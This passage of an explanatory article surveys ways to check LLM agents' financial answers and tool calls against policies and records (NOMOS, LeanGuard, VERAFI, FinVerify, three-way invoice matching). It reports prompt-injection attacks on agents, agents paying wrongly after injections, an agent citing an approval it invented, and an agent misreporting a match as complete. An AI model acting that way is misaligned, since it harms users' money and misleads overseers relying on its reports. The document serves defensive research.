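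Agreement among the three models doesn't protect against a mistake they all make. They use the same variables and descriptions, so if the description of `identityVerified` were "the customer has provided identification", all three would probably accept the passport copy.

Human review can correct the description. In the Ryanair case, reviewers spent several hours resolving ambiguities, such as whether a passenger who travels after a five-hour delay can still claim a refund. After their revisions, wrongful confirmations on 62 test items fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers confirmed rose from 25% to 45.5%. The test included only 18 answers that the service shouldn't confirm, so the true rate of wrongful confirmation could be as high as about 15%. The reviewers had also held back only about a third of the items from the revision. Reviewing a larger policy would take much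 longer, since a 274-page document produced 1,467 rules.

IBM researchers found that the quality of the translated rules can limit the accuracy of the whole system. In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) had language models extract facts from each question and a solver apply the rules. Three of the four models they tested reached between 94% and 100% accuracy on airline baggage fees, but all four scored 31% on income tax. All four used the same tax rules, which another model had translated once. Because the solver is deterministic and the four models differ widely in ability, their identical scores suggest that the translated rules were incomplete. Without the solver, though, the same models scored at most 10% on tax.

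Using formal logic made no consistent difference on workplace conduct rules, where accuracy was above 90% with or without it. Applying these rules takes judgement, which the language model makes before the solver starts. A bank rule about "unusual" transfers would have the same problem.

### False facts and unfinished checks

Repeated translation and a review of the rules don't show whether the premises are true. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. The service might mark the claim as valid if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. According to the same documentation, the service also does not protect against prompt injection.

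The agent itself can supply a false premise. An and colleagues translate "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" into the premise that you have at least $50 and the conclusion that you can enter. If an agent wrote that a transfer may proceed since a second employee has approved it, the approval could become a premise, and the result would be valid even if the agent had invented the approval. A bank can avoid this by having code read `secondApproval` from the bank's own approval records.

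The service also leaves enforcement to the customer's software, because it returns findings but never blocks anything, according to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*. Some ways of calling the service skip the check without an error if the developer hasn't marked the text to examine, and the only sign is a usage count of zero. If the service can't translate any of the text, AWS suggests treating the answer as off-topic and showing it to the user without validation. That may suit a chatbot, but software that releases money should hold the transfer unless it receives a valid result that covers the whole conclusion.

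When the service doesn't confirm an answer, the customer's software can send the findings back to the model and ask it to revise the answer. In An and colleagues' test on policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of valid answers from 9% to 46%. But a revised answer can be valid without settling the question. The undecided answer about the $14,500 transfer might become "The transfer may proceed if a second employee approves it". That statement follows from the policy, but software that paid on every valid result would send the money without the approval.

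### From conclusions to actions: NOMOS

AWS's *Prove it part 2* recommends Automated Reasoning checks for what a model writes and a separate product, with rules written in the Cedar language, for what an agent does. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) extends the translation of written policies to actions by compiling a policy into rules that ordinary code applies to each tool call. A language model helps write the rules but doesn't help enforce them. The code checks these rules against facts taken only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that someone has approved a payment.

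NOMOS has two types of rule. A precondition blocks a tool until a condition holds, and a prohibition blocks it while a condition holds. The second-approval rule could take either form.

| Approval record | Precondition: a second employee has approved | Prohibition: a second employee has refused |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Payment allowed | Payment allowed |
| Refused | Payment blocked | Payment blocked |
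| Missing | Payment blocked | **Payment allowed** |

If the approval record is missing, the precondition blocks the payment because it requires evidence of approval, while the prohibition doesn't because it requires evidence of refusal. A rule against paying companies on a sanctions list has the same weakness if the lookup fails. A safer version would require a completed lookup that found no match. In NOMOS, preconditions are the preferred form for policy sentences about confirmation and authorization.

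Yu and colleagues saw prohibitions fail in this way when they tested NOMOS on AgentDojo. One prohibition against unknown recipients read a field named `recipient`, but the email tool's field was named `recipients`, so the rule never applied. In the Slack tasks, a similar mismatch let 15 of 105 attacks through. A check that compares the rules with the tools' fields found the problem, and none of the attacks succeeded after the repair. But the agent then completed only 14.3% of legitimate Slack tasks, down from 57.1%, because many of those tasks involve messaging people or channels that the agent finds by reading.

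Other translation errors would have blocked legitimate work. One policy required agents to authenticate customers before doing anything else, and the language model turned this into a rule that also blocked the tools for authenticating them. Code repaired or rejected 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer because of structural faults like this.

Structural checks can't detect a rule that works but has the wrong meaning. A phone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The language model turned this into a rule that prohibited requesting payment while a bill was overdue, the opposite of the policy. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying earlier conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests made during successful tasks. A company could test its own payment rules on past transactions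 in the same way.

### Results for NOMOS

Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service simulation used in Sah and colleagues' study of verifiers. They counted violations using handwritten rules separate from the ones NOMOS enforced. The table shows results with Gemma-4-26B as the agent's model.

| Measure | Airline, no rules | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no rules | NOMOS, retail |
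|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to records that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Most of the refusals were for changes that the customer hadn't confirmed. The researchers required a new confirmation for each change. If one "yes" could cover several announced changes, the airline violation rate without NOMOS would be 36.8% instead of 66.3%. The retail gain in the last row would nearly disappear, but the airline gain would remain significant. Both sets of rules leave out parts of the written policies, so some violations could go unnoticed.

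In AgentDojo's simulated bank, NOMOS reduced attack success from 46.5% to zero in 288 test cases. With no attack present, utility fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks that drop could be due to chance. AgentDojo has no written policy, so the researchers wrote one that allows payments only to people whom the user has named or who appear in the account's transaction history. This blocks payments to the attacker's account, but also payment of a legitimate bill from a new payee if the account number appears only in the bill.

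The benchmark counted zero successful attacks, but in eight of the 288 cases, the agent responded to an injection by improperly paying somebody in the transaction history. These cases didn't count because the attacker received nothing. With another model, Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 cases and cost the user $41,250, mostly through four payments of $10,000 in a task where the user had only asked a question.

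An attacker might also appear in the user's transaction history by sending them a small payment, like the two-cent transfer in the bunq case. AgentDojo's attackers can't create transactions, so the test didn't cover this. A safer rule would count only people the user has paid before. Outsiders can't fully reproduce the results because the researchers' company, Corners, has not released the software.

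### LeanGuard: proving that the checker follows its rules

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify mathematical proofs. Their system, LeanGuard, allows a tool call only if four conditions hold:

allow = (at least one permit applies) ∧ (every relevant requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no rule meets missing or invalid data)

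The last condition also makes prohibitions fail safely. If a rule forbids payments to sanctioned companies and the sanctions result is missing, LeanGuard treats the gap as an error and refuses the payment. Rules can also refer to earlier events, such as by requiring that the agent has already looked up an account or that it uses each approval only once.

Sankar and colleagues proved that LeanGuard allows a call exactly when the formal policy permits it. A language model helped draft that policy and people corrected it. The researchers acknowledge that the proofs can't detect mistakes made at that stage.

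In tests on τ²-bench with five Qwen models, agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids when they ran without LeanGuard, and none when they ran with it, as the design guarantees. Agents that received only a refusal completed 68.9% of tasks, compared with 72.7% without LeanGuard. Agents that were also told which rule was broken and given a hint completed 70.9%, not significantly fewer than without LeanGuard.

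The team also measured prompt injection with a benchmark called DTap.

| DTap result | No guard | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

These agents had permission to read data but not to change anything, which explains much of the protection and most of the lost work. In finance, no direct attack succeeded, but the agents completed no legitimate tasks either. The results are therefore weak evidence about how an agent with permission to make some payments would perform. In telecom, where tasks rarely required changes, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4% while the task completion rate stayed at about 75%.

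LeanGuard did not allow any calls that changed anything in the 289 attacks that still succeeded. The harm was in the agents' answers, for example when an agent told a customer the wrong amount for a bill. Catching that error requires comparing the answer with the bill, a problem that *VERAFI* (2025) addresses for financial documents.

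## Checking figures and claims against source documents: VERAFI

To catch a wrong amount in an agent's answer, software has to find the bill and check the amount against it. The check is harder when the answer contains several statements, or a figure the agent calculated that appears in no document.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that checks each statement separately. Suppose the agent tells the office manager, "Harlow Paper's November invoice is for $1,840, which is 13% more than October's, and the goods have arrived."

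1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and labels each by type, such as a stated number, a comparison or a calculated figure.
2. A search finds the passage or table cell that bears on each claim.
3. A trained model decides whether this evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or says nothing about it.
4. For a calculated figure, the software picks one of 47 formulas, takes the inputs from the documents and works out the result itself.

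| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The November invoice is for $1,840 | Invoice total: $1,840.00 | Supported |
| That is 13% more than October's | October's total: $1,600.00; (1,840 − 1,600) / 1,600 = 15% | Contradicted |
| The goods have arrived | No delivery record found | Unverifiable |

The agent had divided the $240 increase by November's total instead of October's.

FinGround accepts a calculated figure within 0.5% of its own result, to allow for rounding. That suits a percentage in a report, but on Harlow's invoice it would let through an error of $9.20, so a payment amount should match to the cent. In the researchers' test, the trained model found 90.2% of unsupported claims, but only 71.4% when the stated value was within 5% of the true one.

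Keeping "contradicted" and "unverifiable" claims separate lets a reviewer know what to do next. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) gives real examples of both. One memo stated that a company hadn't disclosed its comparable sales growth, but the company's filing did disclose it. Another claim put the average customer purchase at $89.11, but that figure wasn't in the source documents. It may have been correct, but a reviewer would have to check it elsewhere.

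*CLAIMGATE* (2026) tested a checker for spoken claims on 141 examples and found that searching for source documents cut its serious errors, such as calling a true claim false, from 20 to five. Without the documents, the model relied on its own confident and often mistaken knowledge of state traffic law.

### How VERAFI answers a financial question

*VERAFI*, by two AWS researchers, adds its safeguards while the agent writes the answer. Suppose a user asks for a company's return on assets.

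1. Software splits the company's filings into passages of 500 characters and finds the 15 closest in meaning to the question.
2. Another model compares each passage with the question and keeps the best three.
3. The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4, takes the figures from these passages and does the arithmetic with a calculator or a short Python program. If a figure is missing, it can search the web.
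4. The agent's prompt also contains accounting rules, and it tells the model to check its calculations against them.

One rule defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets. If a company earned $12 million while its assets grew from $180 million to $220 million, its return on assets is 12 / 200, or 6%. An agent that used only the year-end assets would get 5.5%, and checking the division with a calculator wouldn't reveal the mistake.

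The researchers generated more than 80 such rules with Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, but no solver tests VERAFI's answers. The published prompt lists the rules in plain English, the software shortens the list if it is too long, and the model may misapply or ignore any rule. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) therefore describes VERAFI as guidance during writing that complements a check of the finished answer.

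The test used questions about filings from American Water Works, AMD, American Express and Boeing. A language model judged whether each answer was factually correct.

| System | Factual correctness |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 7.1% |
| Search by meaning | 33.3% |
| Search by meaning, keeping the best three passages | 52.4% |
| The same, with an agent, calculation tools and web search | 90.4% |
| The same, with the accounting rules | 94.7% |

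The agent, its tools and web search together added 38 points. The researchers didn't test them separately, but web search may account for much of the gain, because the best search of the filings had a recall of only 66.7% and a calculator can't supply a missing figure.

The rules added 4.3 points, which is weak evidence that they help, because the test was probably so small that a single question was worth more than that. The paper doesn't give the number of questions, but every recall score in it is a multiple of 1/21, which suggests there were about 21.

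### Recomputing a figure from official records

Code that repeats the agent's own calculation will also repeat its mistakes. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, give an example in which a model put Texas Instruments' current assets for 2025 at $8,946 million. Four figures in the filing do add up to that:

3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 2,102 = 8,946

But US companies also file their accounts in a machine-readable format, XBRL, which can specify the items that make up each total. For Texas Instruments, the formula has a fifth item, $4,804 million of inventory:

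3,225 + 1,656 + 1,963 + 4,804 + 2,102 = 13,750

FinVerify took the formula from the company's filing rather than from the model, so it rejected the answer. Hall and colleagues' system, VeriFin, works in a similar way, and gives no verdict when it can't establish the inputs or the formula. They tested it on the answers that the model Qwen3-30B gave to 600 questions about company filings. A language-model judge accepted 166 correct answers and 87 wrong ones, while VeriFin accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones.

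Financial agents make far more errors in choosing inputs than in arithmetic. Guan and colleagues used a language model to classify the causes of 190 wrong answers from such agents. It assigned 145 to wrong, missing or unsupported evidence and only two to errors of arithmetic or accounting identity. Nobody checked these labels, but the gap is too wide for labelling mistakes to matter much. In one case, an agent read the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen 8.9%, when it had risen 65.6%.

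### Matching an invoice with the order and the delivery

The buyer can usually check a supplier's invoice, which has no corresponding official filing, against a purchase order and a record of what arrived. Accountants call this a three-way match. Suppose the warehouse has now recorded Harlow's delivery.

| Item | Invoice | Purchase order | Delivery record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes of paper | 40 at $38.00 = $1,520.00 | 40 at $38.00 | **35** |
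| Packs of envelopes | 20 at $16.00 = $320.00 | 20 at $16.00 | 20 |
| Total | $1,840.00 | $1,840.00 | |

Code first multiplies each quantity by its price and adds the lines, which gives $1,840.00, the total on the invoice. It then compares each line with the order, and they all match. But the delivery record shows five fewer boxes than the invoice, so Harlow has charged $190 for paper that never arrived. This invoice would have passed an allowlist, a payment limit and a check of the account holder's name.

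The match has to use current records. In one task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), an agent matches six invoices while someone corrects a delivery record to remove rejected goods, so one invoice no longer matches. The match must also cover every required field. *TRACE* (2026) describes an agent that found a $45,000 purchase order for a $45,000 invoice and declared the three-way match satisfied, although the same record showed the procurement department's approval was still pending.

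Some comparisons need a language model because the documents use different words for the same thing. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) uses code to check the billing codes and quantities against a fee catalog, and uses a model only to judge whether the doctor's notes describe the service on the bill. The model must quote the passage it relies on. FinVerify has a similar requirement, and its code discards any quotation that doesn't appear in the source. That check catches invented quotations, but the model can still misread a genuine passage.

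Consistency checks can also raise false alarms when a document leaves something out. In *FinVerBench*, Panda (2026) altered single figures in the accounts of 43 large US companies. A program with 15 fixed rules flagged none of the unaltered accounts but caught only 52.8% of the errors. With 30 rules, it caught every error but also flagged all the unaltered accounts, because some of the added rules assumed that the accounts listed every item.

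Language models made the same assumption. Nine of 14 wrongly flagged at least 95% of the unaltered accounts, though Panda's prompt may have encouraged this by listing simplified sums to check. GPT-4.1, for example, added up Cisco's visible current assets, got $18.2 billion, and treated the stated total of $35.0 billion as an error, but the difference came from items not shown. An invoice summary that omits shipping or tax could cause the same false alarm.

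A three-way match won't catch a fraud if the forger supplies all three documents. Suppose Northgate Billing, the forger's company, emails an invoice for $1,840 and attaches a forged purchase order and a forged, signed delivery note. The lines add up, and the quantities and prices agree across the documents. An agent that takes them all from the email will find a match, and the bank's records will show that Northgate holds the account.

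The software should instead take the order from the buyer's purchasing system and the delivery from the warehouse's records. Northgate would not appear in either. An employee who could add false entries to both systems could still get the payment through.

### Agreement among repeated answers

When there is no record to check an answer against, software can send the model the same question several times and flag answers that differ, as SelfCheckGPT does. If the total on a scanned invoice is blurred, for example, the model may give a different number each time.

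But the answers can all share an error. A confusing layout that misleads the model once may mislead it every time, and the three answers would then match even though they are wrong.

In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer. They asked four small models each factual question three times and looked at the questions that a model never got right. Qwen2.5 7B gave the same wrong answer at least twice on 59% to 77% of these questions, depending on the question set, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 62% to 67%. When asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered baseball all three times, but he plays football.

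Disagreement was almost useless for detecting these repeated errors. Its AUROC for separating them from correct answers was between 0.34 and 0.55 (guessing gives 0.5), compared with 0.80 to 0.96 for errors that varied. Part of that gap arises because the researchers used agreement to sort the errors into the two groups, but a smaller gap remained when they measured variation in other ways. The rate of repetition may be higher or lower in larger models.

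In tests of 16 models, *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) similarly found that scores from several detection methods tracked whether a model's answers were consistent more closely than whether they were correct.

Using models from different companies removes some shared errors, but a false statement in a document they all read can still mislead them all. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that three companies' models could reach an agreement score of 0.96 while attacks with false documents succeeded nearly 99% of the time. If a forger has changed the account number on Harlow's invoice, every model will read the forger's number correctly and agree on it. Agreement is therefore a poor reason to pay an invoice, though disagreement is still a good reason to send it to a person.

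### Error rates in both directions

In a November 2026 study, Guan and colleagues measured how often FinVerify and a language-model judge accepted wrong answers and rejected correct ones. They tested both on 357 answers from financial agents, 190 of them wrong, and on 600 answers about totals in company filings, 99 of them wrong.

| Answers | Checker | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | No decision |
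|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial agents | Language-model judge | 63.2% | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| Financial agents | FinVerify | 11.1% | 38.9% | 18.8% |
| Totals in filings | Language-model judge | 4.0% | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| Totals in filings | FinVerify | 1.0% | 3.4% | 0.7% |

FinVerify was good at both accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones on the filings, where official figures and formulas were available for nearly every question. The agents' answers were longer and involved more interpretation, and FinVerify rejected many that were correct.

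Suppose an agent gives 1,000 financial answers, 100 of them wrong, and the error rates for agents' answers hold. The judge would accept about 898 answers, 7.0% of them wrong. FinVerify would accept about 383, 2.9% of them wrong, and leave the other 617 for a person to review.

The comparison's design favors FinVerify. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, couldn't see the filing tables that FinVerify consulted. A stronger model with the same records would probably have done better. The researchers also designed FinVerify's checks after studying the same 190 wrong answers.

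How often a detector misses errors also depends on the kind of error. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Binary Detection*, planted errors in answers about company filings and found that a language-model detector missed 6.8% of the numerical errors but 38.2% of the reasoning errors.

*When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) tested seven models on 3,396 claims about New York court decisions, giving them the full text of the decisions. On average, the models failed to confirm 2.2% of the supported claims, but wrongly accepted 4.3% of the claims that a decision contradicted and 15.4% of those it didn't address. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted 3.5% of all the unsupported claims, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, accepted 19.2%.

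Models sometimes used background knowledge to fill a gap in the decision. One claim described a conviction for leaving the scene of an accident in which someone was injured. The decision gave only the law's number, but most of the models identified the offense from that number and marked the claim as supported.

The same tendency could be expensive with invoices. A model might treat an invoice as a sign of delivery and accept the claim that Harlow's goods have arrived, even though no record shows it. Code that checks for a delivery record would find none and hold the payment.
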